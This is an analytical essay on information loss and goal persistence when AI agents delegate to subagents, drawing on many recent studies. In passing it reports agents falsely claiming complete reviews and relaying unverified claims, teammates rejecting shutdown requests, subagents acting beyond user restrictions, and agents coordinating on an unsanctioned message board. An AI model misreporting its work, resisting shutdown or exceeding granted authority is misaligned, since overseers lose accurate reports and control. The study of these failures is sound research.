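Working faster doesn't always lead to a higher score. In six pairs of Claude Code runs on delta and solar, the Opus 5.5 team was ahead after two hours every time, but a single agent with four hours reached about the same score on average. Sun and colleagues also trained a version of their folding agent that could run branches in parallel. It read 110 web pages on average and answered 61.3% of the questions correctly, while the version that worked through one branch at a time read 80 pages and answered 62.0% correctly.

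## What do a parent and a subagent not know about each other's work?

A parent agent and its subagent keep separate histories, so no single context contains everything they have found. The subagent doesn't have the parent's history or the reasons for its request. The parent receives the subagent's report but not the steps behind it, and subagents running in parallel don't have one another's findings. Each of these gaps is an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a task has relevant information that another lacks.

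### Private findings among extra samples

Extra samples all start with the same information because they share a prompt, but tools can give them different information as they work. Of forty attempts at the settings bug, perhaps only one opens the server log and finds the real error. A majority vote on which file is faulty discards the reasoning behind each answer, so the attempt that read the log counts no more than any other.

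Subagents and samples therefore differ in degree. A subagent starts without some of the parent's information, whereas every sample starts with everything the developer wrote. A sample also finishes the whole task using what it found itself, while a parent agent must continue from what another run found.

Errors combine differently when subagents do different tasks than when samples answer the same question. Suppose each run's report is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three samples that answer the same question is wrong 2.8% of the time. A parent agent that needs three different reports gets at least one wrong report 27.1% of the time, and has no duplicate reports to check them against.

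### Requests without their reasons

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, looked for coordination failures in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Annotators read 1,062 sessions in which the agents could use subagents and found 804 failures in 650 of them. In 23 of these failures, a subagent's brief left out some of the task's requirements. For example, one task was to rebuild a Python library called icecream, which had to export certain details about itself. The parent agent didn't tell the subagent responsible for the list of exports to update it, and the subagent left it unchanged. The finished library still passed every test.

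In another 25 instances, a replacement subagent started without the progress an earlier attempt had made. In one Claude Code session, the parent agent kept restarting a stalled design task with the same brief. Each replacement reread the source code and repeated the same experiments. After four attempts, the session reached its deadline with only a configuration file written.

A subagent that doesn't know the purpose of a request also has trouble deciding what to report. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested this with a lookup task. One agent has a service manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knows which error code a customer needs to look up. If the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, it has to send the whole manual. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases without the code, and in all 100 when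 the other agent sent the code first. The results were the same for two sizes of Qwen3.5.

The advantage of asking first depended on the limit. When Chu and Shen compressed the manual enough to fit in 64 tokens, sending all of it worked just as well. But developers usually want subagents to return short results, so a subagent often has to choose what to include. In Willison's example, that choice was easy because the brief listed exactly what to find.

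### The cost of an omitted fact

Tran and Kiela rely on an inequality under which a message can't contain more information about the answer than its source. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out how much worse the result is when the message contains less. They describe a multi-agent system as a delegated decision network, in which agents observe evidence and pass messages to a final agent that makes the decision.

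Suppose the final agent has to give a probability for each possible answer, and let Y be the correct one. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to Y. If it reads only a message M instead of the full history H from which another agent wrote M, its lowest possible expected loss rises by:

I(Y;H|M)

This is how much information about Y an agent would gain from H after reading M. With either text, the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probabilities given what it has read, and that loss equals its remaining uncertainty about Y. An agent that has H learns nothing more about Y from M, so the difference in loss is the uncertainty left after reading M that reading H would remove.

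When the parent sends a brief b, M is b and the formula applies directly. When the subagent sends back a return r, the source is the subagent's trajectory t. The parent also has its own history H, so by reading only r it misses I(Y;t|r,H), the information about Y that t would add to r and H.

Suppose a subagent clicks Save in the settings window and gets an authorization error. It logs out, logs in again and clicks Save, and this time it works. It returns only "Save fails with an authorization error". The parent agent then has to choose between correcting the window's permission check and making the application renew expired logins, without knowing that Save worked after a new login.

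Suppose that, among bugs with this return, the permission check is at fault 80% of the time and an expired login 20% of the time. Suppose too that the second click always shows which it is. With only the return, the parent agent's lowest expected loss is:

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

The loss would be zero with the omitted fact, so the omission raises the average loss by 0.50. If the parent agent always picks the likelier repair, it will be wrong in a fifth of such cases, including this one.

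The same omission does no harm if the parent agent only needs to find the function that sends the request. How much it matters depends on what the parent decides later, and the subagent may not know about that decision because it can't read the parent's history. A subagent that doesn't know the reasons for its task is therefore more likely to omit a fact the parent needs.

Ao and colleagues also show that when a message passes through several agents, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each stage. For example, a subagent might summarize its own subagent's report, and the parent agent might later compact that summary. Later stages can't recover a lost fact unless an agent looks at the evidence again.

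The formula assumes an ideal reader, as Tran and Kiela's argument does, so it doesn't count any benefit from a shorter context. In an experiment with 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini was right 90.7% of the time by itself. A relay of three agents was right 43.5% of the time, and a relay of five 22.5%, which is worse than guessing among four options. When three agents passed on probabilities instead, they were right 75.2% of the time. These results show how much poor messages can reduce accuracy. Delegation doesn't require such large losses, because an agent that simply passed on its answer would have lost almost nothing.

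### Reports that the parent agent can't check

Rereading a return can't recover what it left out. Ao and colleagues prove that for an ideal reader, another review of M never lowers the best achievable loss, while a test that provides new evidence can. In the example, the parent agent could reread the return ten times and still be 80% sure of the wrong repair, but clicking Save once after a new login would settle the question.

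That return was incomplete but true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied reports that claim work the agent didn't do. They gave twelve models sets of files to review, each small enough to fit in the model's context window, then checked the recorded tool calls to see which files the agent or its subagents had read. A file counted as read if they had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

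Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that looked at every file missed 32.4%. The experiment tested main agents' reports to users, not subagents' returns to parents. But a parent that reads only what its subagent returns is in much the same position as a user who reads only the final report.

In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them increased the share of runs that covered every file. But when reviews were still incomplete, the models claimed they were complete or failed to mention the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without.

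A main agent that delegates may not know that its subagents skipped a file. If it then claims the review was complete, the claim still counts as false, because the researchers combined the tool calls of all the agents. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, since the GPT models were misleading in nearly all their incomplete runs even when they worked alone. The comparison for the Claude models is also imperfect, because delegation made more reviews complete and the ones that remained incomplete may have been harder.

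A subagent's false claims can also reach the user. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An agentic sample may also make false claims in its report, but they don't matter if a test suite selects the answer, because the selection depends on running the code, not on the report. They could matter if a judge model chose between samples by reading their reports.

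### Subagents that can't see one another's work

When agents divide up a program, they can leave out a part that more than one of them needs. This happened with a Lua interpreter, which Lyu and colleagues ran as an extra case outside their main sets of tasks. The Codex main agent wrote the core of the interpreter and gave each of Lua's nine standard libraries to a subagent. The libraries for debugging and for coroutines (functions that can pause and resume) both have to use the interpreter's call stack, its record of which functions are currently running. No agent provided that call stack. A single agent's program passed 76 tests that the team's program failed, and 69 of those tests needed the call stack.

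The team's libraries passed a few tests that the single agent's program failed, but the team did worse overall. Lyu and colleagues attribute the loss to an interface that no agent was responsible for. The subagents had separate conversations but shared files, so they could have read any part of the core that was already on disk. So an agent may have known that the call stack was missing but not been assigned to write it. Each setup was run only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

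Another case from Li and colleagues shows that passing on the information isn't always enough. A parent agent in Kimi Code divided a library called verifiers among five subagents but assigned its central module to none of them. One subagent reported that missing classes prevented it from testing the whole library. The finished library still passed none of the official tests.

Missing information is a clearer cause of failure in the python-fsutil case. The subagents that wrote the library and its tests had no complete shared specification. One wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run produced nine failures, and the parent agent had to reconcile the two versions. An extra sample could make the same mistake, but it would have the function in context when it wrote the test.

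Psychologists study a related problem with hidden profiles. *Consilience* (2026) describes these as tasks in which the facts all group members share point to a plausible but inferior choice, and finding the best one requires combining facts that individual members hold alone. A 2012 meta-analysis found that groups discussed much more shared than unique information and were less likely to find the best choice than groups whose members all had the full information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of language models consistently failed on an initial set of these tasks, and it introduces a benchmark of 65 tasks. Similarly, agents in the split-clue test in *PACE* rarely passed on everything they knew.

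A parent agent has an advantage over a member of such a group, because it reads what every subagent returns and can combine the results. It can still miss a fact that a subagent left out because the fact seemed unimportant on its own.

Chu and Shen give an example in which two agents can't find the answer because they share conclusions instead of facts. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order and the delivery match. Combining the two estimates still gives 50%, but if the agents told each other the connector types, they would know whether they match.

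In a larger version with several product specifications, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications to a model did so in all 60. But probabilities are sometimes an adequate summary. When three agents had independent readings from sensors on the same machine, a formula that counted their shared evidence only once recovered the exact combined probability from their estimates.

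### How often missing information causes failures

In the study by Li and colleagues, problems with managing context accounted for only 75 of the 804 failures (9.3%), including the incomplete briefs and uninformed retries described above. In another 18 cases, the parent agent declared the task complete without fully checking the combined result. Five cases involved missing specifications between subagents, and the annotators found only one handoff that lost information. Uncoordinated writes to shared files accounted for 213 cases.

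These counts may understate the problem, because a lossy return is harder to identify than a case where two agents overwrote the same file. The annotator has to notice a fact in the subagent's transcript that the return left out, then connect the omission with a later mistake.

Some of the file conflicts also involve missing information. In one Claude Code session, two subagents independently deleted and recreated the same temporary folder. One then continued with the other's test data without noticing.

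Short returns sometimes contain what the parent needs. In a set of security exercises in Codex, a subagent identified a mathematical requirement for recovering a cryptographic key while the parent was writing the rest of the solution. The parent used it to correct its method and passed every check, whereas an agent working alone failed the task.

### What the remedies restore

| Remedy | Information it restores | Context it uses |
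|---|---|---|
| Fuller brief | Whatever the parent agent chooses to add from its history | The length of the brief, in both windows |
| Fork | The parent agent's whole history | That whole history, in every fork |
| Returned files | The work and notes that the subagent saved | A reference, plus anything the parent agent opens |
| Readable transcript | The subagent's recorded steps | Up to the length of the whole trajectory |
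| Follow-up question | A fact that the parent agent knows to ask for | One question and one answer |
| Trained delegation | Nothing directly, but briefs and returns may improve | Only the messages themselves |

Longer messages soon use up the space that delegation was supposed to save. As *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out, a window of W tokens can hold at most W/m messages of m tokens each. If the nine Lua subagents had each returned 20,000 tokens, a parent agent with 40,000 tokens of history and a 200,000-token window couldn't have read all 180,000 at once.

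A fuller brief doesn't always help, either. In one Claude Code session that Li and colleagues describe, a subagent received an 80,000-character brief that combined the findings of earlier investigations. It still repeated much of the investigation and was interrupted before it produced the required file. Chu and Shen found a milder version of this problem with a compressed manual of 1,024 entries. The complete manual fit in the message, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When it was allowed eight times as much reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly.

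One relevant detail can be more useful than added length. A sentence specifying the format of file permissions would have prevented that mismatch in python-fsutil, but the parent has to know about the interface before the subagents start. Forks don't solve this, since they can't see each other's later decisions.

Returning files is an efficient way to pass on finished work, but the files don't show why the subagent rejected other approaches unless it saved notes about them. A readable transcript can show this, and the parent can search it for one fact without reading the whole thing.

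Even a complete record may not show whether a report is accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 claims into those that the records contradict and those that go beyond the evidence. It leaves another 56 unresolved because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time.

A follow-up question uses little context and draws on the subagent's existing conversation. In Codex, for instance, the main agent can send a finished subagent more work. In the settings example, the parent could ask whether Save worked after a new login, but it would first have to suspect that the login mattered.

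The agents also have to carry out the exchange properly. When Chu and Shen repeated the lookup task with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, it left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. Asking first gave 35 correct answers, compared with 37 when the agent with the manual sent entries without being asked.

Training could improve what agents choose to send. Sun and colleagues' folding agent did better on web research when its training also penalized poor use of its temporary branches. But those branches can read the main thread, so the result is weak evidence that training would teach a parent agent to write better briefs for subagents that can't read its history.

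## Does a separate context give a subagent goals that persist?

A subagent that doesn't know the reason for its task can't easily tell when the task no longer matters. Suppose the parent agent asks a subagent to reproduce the settings bug in a browser, then finds the cause in the server log while the subagent is still working. Unless the subagent gets a message, it will keep clicking Save. It now has a goal that the parent no longer has, which might suggest that a separate context gives subagents goals of their own.

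### Three properties of a persistent subgoal

A persistent subgoal is a delegated aim that keeps governing action over many steps, after its reason has lapsed or after the result has gone back to the parent. This definition combines three properties that can occur separately:

- The aim governs many steps. If a researcher changed the aim in the brief, the subagent's actions would change throughout the run.
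- The aim outlasts its reason. The subagent keeps working on it after the parent has stopped needing the result.
- The aim outlasts the return. It still affects what an agent does after the subagent has reported back.

All three claims are about behaviour. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested that treating a complex system as if it had goals can yield useful predictions, and they make no claims about the model's internal states.

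The second property is the hardest to judge. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), the field has no standard criterion for separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation. The settings bug has the same problem, because the parent might still use the browser steps for a regression test after finding the cause. A fair test needs a change that makes the old task useless.

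Agentic samples often have the first property. An agent that attempts the whole repair may spend fifty steps reproducing the failure before it edits a file. A comparison with subagents therefore has to give both the same tools and number of steps, or it may only show that long runs contain more subgoals than short ones.

A single agent can also have the second property. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent whose first search identified the actress it needed for the next step. The agent then ran three more searches about the same film, even though its context already contained the information that made them pointless.

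### What the brief adds and what isolation removes

The subagent gets its aim from the brief. If a developer put the same instruction in an existing conversation, the model would pursue the same aim there. A separate context matters because it leaves out the rest of that conversation.

Let e be the discovery that makes the task pointless, such as the entry in the server log. The subagent draws its next action from p(· | b, t), where neither the brief b nor the trajectory t contains e. An agent doing the same work in its own context draws from p(· | H, b, t, e). Either may continue with the old task, the subagent because it lacks e and the single agent despite having it.

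A fresh subagent is interchangeable with an extra sample that has the same starting text, model and tools, so neither can be more persistent than the other. Any difference in practice must come from the wording of the brief, messages that arrive during the run, or what the harness does afterwards.

Subagents and samples do differ in how their instructions are worded, because a sample normally starts from the whole task x. Suppose another developer repairs the save routine during the run. An agent that knows the user's complaint might open the file, see the repair and stop. A subagent whose brief only says "click Save and record the failed request" has less reason to stop. Adding the reason for these steps to the brief would remove much of that difference while keeping the two contexts separate.

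Extra samples can also be out of date. If the user withdraws the bug report, forty samples already in progress will continue unless the harness stops them. The problem is probably more common with subagents, because a parent agent can get new information while its subagents are running, whereas a developer's prompt usually stays the same. Forks have the problem too, because a fork's copy of the parent's history includes the original reason for its task but ends when the fork starts.

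Isolation can also get rid of old goals. After the parent changes direction, it can brief a new subagent without mentioning the abandoned plan. Whether this helps depends on how strongly old goals affect a model when they are still in its context.

### Temporary goals in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a temporary goal that it had to drop later. The agent managed a stock portfolio, and its lasting goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. But it first had to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that this had happened, return to the lasting goal and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, and the researchers scored the next ten.

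They measured two kinds of drift, comparing each with a run that had no profit phase. Drift through action is the fall in the share of the available budget invested in low-emission stocks. If that share is 80% in the comparison run and 60% after the profit phase, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much more of the final portfolio is still held in high-emission stocks than in the comparison run.

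Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. A coding agent could similarly drift through inaction if it stopped adding to a temporary workaround but left it in the code.

To test whether length caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that repeats nonsense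 also differs considerably from one that keeps pursuing profits, so this is modest evidence about goals.

### Drift that passes to another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. In tests where stakeholders sent messages arguing for the competing goal, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

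The results were worse when a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini. In one test, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step temporary phase and ten more steps, then another model continued from the full record. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

This takeover resembles a fork more than a fresh subagent, because the new model reads the earlier model's full record. A fresh subagent's brief could leave that record out. The results therefore suggest that a separate context can protect an agent from an inherited goal, if the brief states the current goal.

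A model's own history had a similar effect in another test. After the model had pursued profits for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues rewrote its system prompt to require low emissions but left the conversation unchanged. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profits. Sonnet with thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

The results also depended on the simulated environment. In an emergency room simulation, where agents had to rank patients in a queue, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choice of actions may explain this. They ran only ten trials per setting in the trading simulation and five in the emergency room, so small differences between models mean little.

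### When the user changes the task

A changed request is closer to what happens in a coding session. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces *IntentFlux*, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before asking for the final answer. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, completely solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final requirements directly. With the most changes, they completely solved 18% to 26%.

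The number of messages explains little of this loss. The average score was 0.778 for a single prompt, 0.734 for a control with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.469 with changes. The control doesn't show how much of the loss comes from old requirements rather than from the difficulty of keeping track of edits.

Zhang and colleagues also gave a model a correct statement of the final requirements while keeping the old dialogue in its context. This raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below 0.778. A fresh context with the correct task would avoid the old dialogue, as in the restatement test by Laban and colleagues. But the parent agent would first have to work out the correct task, and when a model did this in *IntentFlux*, the score was only 0.467.

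Compaction didn't reliably solve the problem. Two systems that shortened the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can keep both the old requirement and its replacement, or it can drop the old requirement but keep a plan based on it. If a parent agent writes a brief from such a plan, it passes the old aim to a subagent that has never seen the conversation.

### The nearest tests of delegation

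Shen and colleagues study multi-agent systems and define goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking precedence over the overall goal. They give the example of a verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers, so the searchers keep revising them. The verifier may have put its role ahead of the overall task, or it may just have misjudged the answers.

Their proposed remedy is another model that reads the overall goal and the progress so far, then intervenes when it predicts that doing so will help. After training, it raised single agents' scores by an average of 6.66 points across seven sets of questions, intervening about once per task. In a system with five roles, the trained model raised scores by 5.34 points, while an untrained version lowered them. So outside supervision can help in both arrangements, but these results don't isolate the effect of separate contexts, and some of the advice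 may have helped for reasons unrelated to an obsolete subgoal.

*MasDrift* (2026) examines what happens to a user's restrictions during delegation. It illustrates a failure in which agents pass on the goal at every handoff, but the limit on what they may do weakens and then disappears. Suppose a user asks for a repair but reserves the decision to change the database. A subagent told only to "fix the save failure" wouldn't know about that restriction, so it could change the database without the user's approval.

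Permission can also last longer than it should. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of 695 incidents as cases where authority that a user had granted for one purpose extended to other activities over time. In another 56, the agent's behaviour drifted from its role or from what the user currently wanted. Of these, 43 came from adaptation in less autonomous systems, where the agent carried something over from earlier exchanges. These are counts of collected incidents, so they don't show how often either problem occurs in subagents.

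None of these studies changes a parent agent's goal while fresh subagents are working and then compares those subagents with agentic samples. The evidence that outdated goals persist comes mostly from agents that could still read their old context, so isolation probably did not cause that persistence.

### What lasts after the return in Claude Code

Claude Code has several ways to delegate work, which differ in how long the agent lasts. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents are one-shot, meaning the parent agent can't resume them once they return. During a run, they can pursue an aim for many steps, even after it has become pointless. If the parent gives Explore the same brief again, a new run starts without the old conversation.

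The parent can resume general-purpose and custom subagents. According to Anthropic, a resumed subagent keeps its full conversation, including its earlier tool calls and reasoning. Claude Code stores that conversation in a separate file, which doesn't change when the parent's conversation is compacted. The subagent's goal exists only as text in that file until the parent resumes it, but the resumed subagent may then have a brief that is no longer in the parent's context.

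A parent agent can correct a subagent by messaging it before it returns. Claude Code subagents accept changes of direction from the agent that launched them, so the parent could tell a subagent that it has found the fault in the server log. Their contexts would remain separate, but both would contain the information that made the old task obsolete.

The harness's scheduling can keep an aim active after the agent that set it has stopped. A background subagent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends, and Claude Code notifies the subagent when the command finishes. In non-interactive sessions with fork mode off, a subagent can start another subagent in the background and finish first. The nested subagent then reports to the main conversation.

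A developer can also give a subagent a memory directory that lasts across conversations. Claude Code adds the beginning of the directory's main file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, to the subagent's system prompt. The feature is meant for knowledge such as code patterns and debugging lessons. If an earlier run wrote "keep looking for failures in the settings window" there, a later run could start with that aim despite its fresh context.

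Agent teams are the longest-lasting arrangement. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead agent creates tasks for other agents, called teammates, that each have their own context. After finishing one task, a teammate can claim the next available task from a shared list without a new instruction from the lead.

The task list stays on disk when the session ends, so a resumed session still has its tasks. Claude Code doesn't restore teammates that ran inside the main terminal, so the tasks can outlast the agents that were doing them. Teammates sometimes fail to mark finished work as complete, which leaves an obsolete task on the list and blocks the tasks that depend on it. The lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate can reject the request with an explanation.

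| Arrangement | Many steps | After the reason lapses | After the return | What makes the aim last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot subagent | Yes | Until the run ends | No | Missing information during the run |
| Resumable subagent | Yes | Until the run ends or a correction arrives | If the parent resumes it | The saved conversation |
| Subagent with memory | Yes | Until the run ends or a correction arrives | If the memory file contains the aim | Saved notes |
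| Agent team | Yes | While the task stays on the list | Yes, until an agent completes or removes the task | The task list and the rule for claiming work |
| Agentic sample | Yes | Until the run ends or the harness stops it | If the developer saves and resumes it | The saved session |

A separate context partly explains why a subagent keeps working on an obsolete task during its run. Whether the goal persists after the subagent returns its result depends mostly on what was saved. A single agent with a saved task list could also return to an old goal after a context reset, much as the resumed session in the study by Lyu and colleagues stayed fixed on one open item.

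### Compute or composition

Delegation can be seen as a way to spend inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. On this view, the brief given to a subagent is intermediate text, much like a line of reasoning. The harness runs the model on the brief and puts the result back into the main calculation, and calling that run an "agent" adds nothing to the description. A one-shot search subagent fits this description well.

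According to *SemaClaw* (2026), delegation is qualitatively different from adding reasoning steps, because the parent's context doesn't grow with all the work done on the subtasks. This is a good objection to treating all compute as interchangeable. But it concerns how much work the system can handle, and it can hold even if the subagents have no lasting goals.

On the other reading, delegation creates a composition, a system that can pursue aims no single model call has. One call might search for faults, another repair them and a third decide whether to continue, while only the arrangement of the calls keeps the project going. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) supports part of this reading. It holds that multi-agent systems add risks that can't be reduced to the behaviour of any one agent, and that information asymmetry and diverging objectives can make delegated work depart from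 what the user wanted.

A risk can arise from the whole system without being the system's goal. For example, two subagents can overwrite each other's files even though neither would have caused the problem alone and no one intended the damage.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a useful standard for what would count as added agency. Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources. He argues that such a collection isn't equivalent to a single agent that maximizes a utility function (a value for each possible outcome). On this view, connecting many capable services doesn't by itself produce an agent with a broad goal.

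A test in this spirit would look for an outcome that the system keeps pursuing when its parts change, such as when someone replaces an agent or blocks the usual method. The test would show that this aim comes from the composition only if the outcome were also missing from the user's request, the briefs and the stored task list. Otherwise, the system may just be following written instructions through several calls.

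The verifier that keeps rejecting correct answers fails this test. The system repeats work without being asked to, but replacing the verifier would probably end the repetition. An agent team comes closer to passing, since another teammate can take over an abandoned task. But the lead wrote that task on a list the others can read, so the task's persistence is evidence of robust delegation rather than of a new goal.

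The compute reading therefore describes one-shot subagents well, but a description of a standing team must also include its stored tasks and its rules for assigning them. None of the experiments above shows a system forming a lasting goal that wasn't in any of its instructions.

### Changing the parent's goal midway

A controlled experiment could test whether isolation does more than hide information. It could build on InterruptBench, the benchmark from *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026). InterruptBench uses 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding places on a map, and adds, revises or retracts part of the request while an agent is working. The original tasks allow up to 30 model calls and are checked automatically for success.

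A researcher could compare fresh subagents, forks and agentic samples, all with the same model, tools and step limit. Each agent would work for ten steps, then the researcher would withdraw the parent's goal and allow up to 20 more steps. In only half of the runs, the agent would receive a message about the change. The harness would send this message to the samples, since they have no parent.

If isolation only hides information, the results should look roughly like this:

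| Arrangement | Starting text | Without a message | With a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh subagent | The brief | Continues the old task | Stops |
| Fork | The parent's history and an instruction | Continues the old task | Stops, perhaps later if its history has many steps towards the old goal |
| Agentic sample | The whole task | Continues the old task | Stops |

If fresh subagents continued longer than samples after receiving the same message, the cause would be something other than the missing update, possibly the wording of the brief. To check, the experiment should include a sample that starts from exactly the same text as a fresh subagent. The two should behave alike apart from random variation. If they didn't, the researcher should look for a difference in the harness.

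Another version would leave evidence of the change in a file or on a web page, where the agent might find it. Some briefs would state the reason for the task and others would give only the instruction. If stating the reason made fresh subagents stop as early as samples given the whole task, a fuller brief would fix the problem.

The researcher should count the steps and tokens the agent spends on the old task after the change, and check whether it undoes earlier actions that no longer serve the user. The trading experiments show that this second check can reveal a failure that looking only at new actions would miss. *AgentChangeBench* (2025), which tests what happens when the goal changes during 315 customer-service tasks, also measures efficiency, redundant work and recovery. These measures would help distinguish an agent that changes course immediately from one that reaches the right result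 after much wasted work.

The runs would also have to stay independent, which separate contexts don't guarantee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

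A researcher could test whether a subagent's aim persists after it returns its result by giving each agent a second, unrelated task. One group would resume the old conversation, another would start fresh, and a third would start fresh with a memory file from the first run. If the old aim affected only the first and third groups, the saved conversation and memory file probably preserved it. If it also affected agents that started fresh without the file, the researcher would need to look for another cause, such as changes the first run left in the shared working directory.
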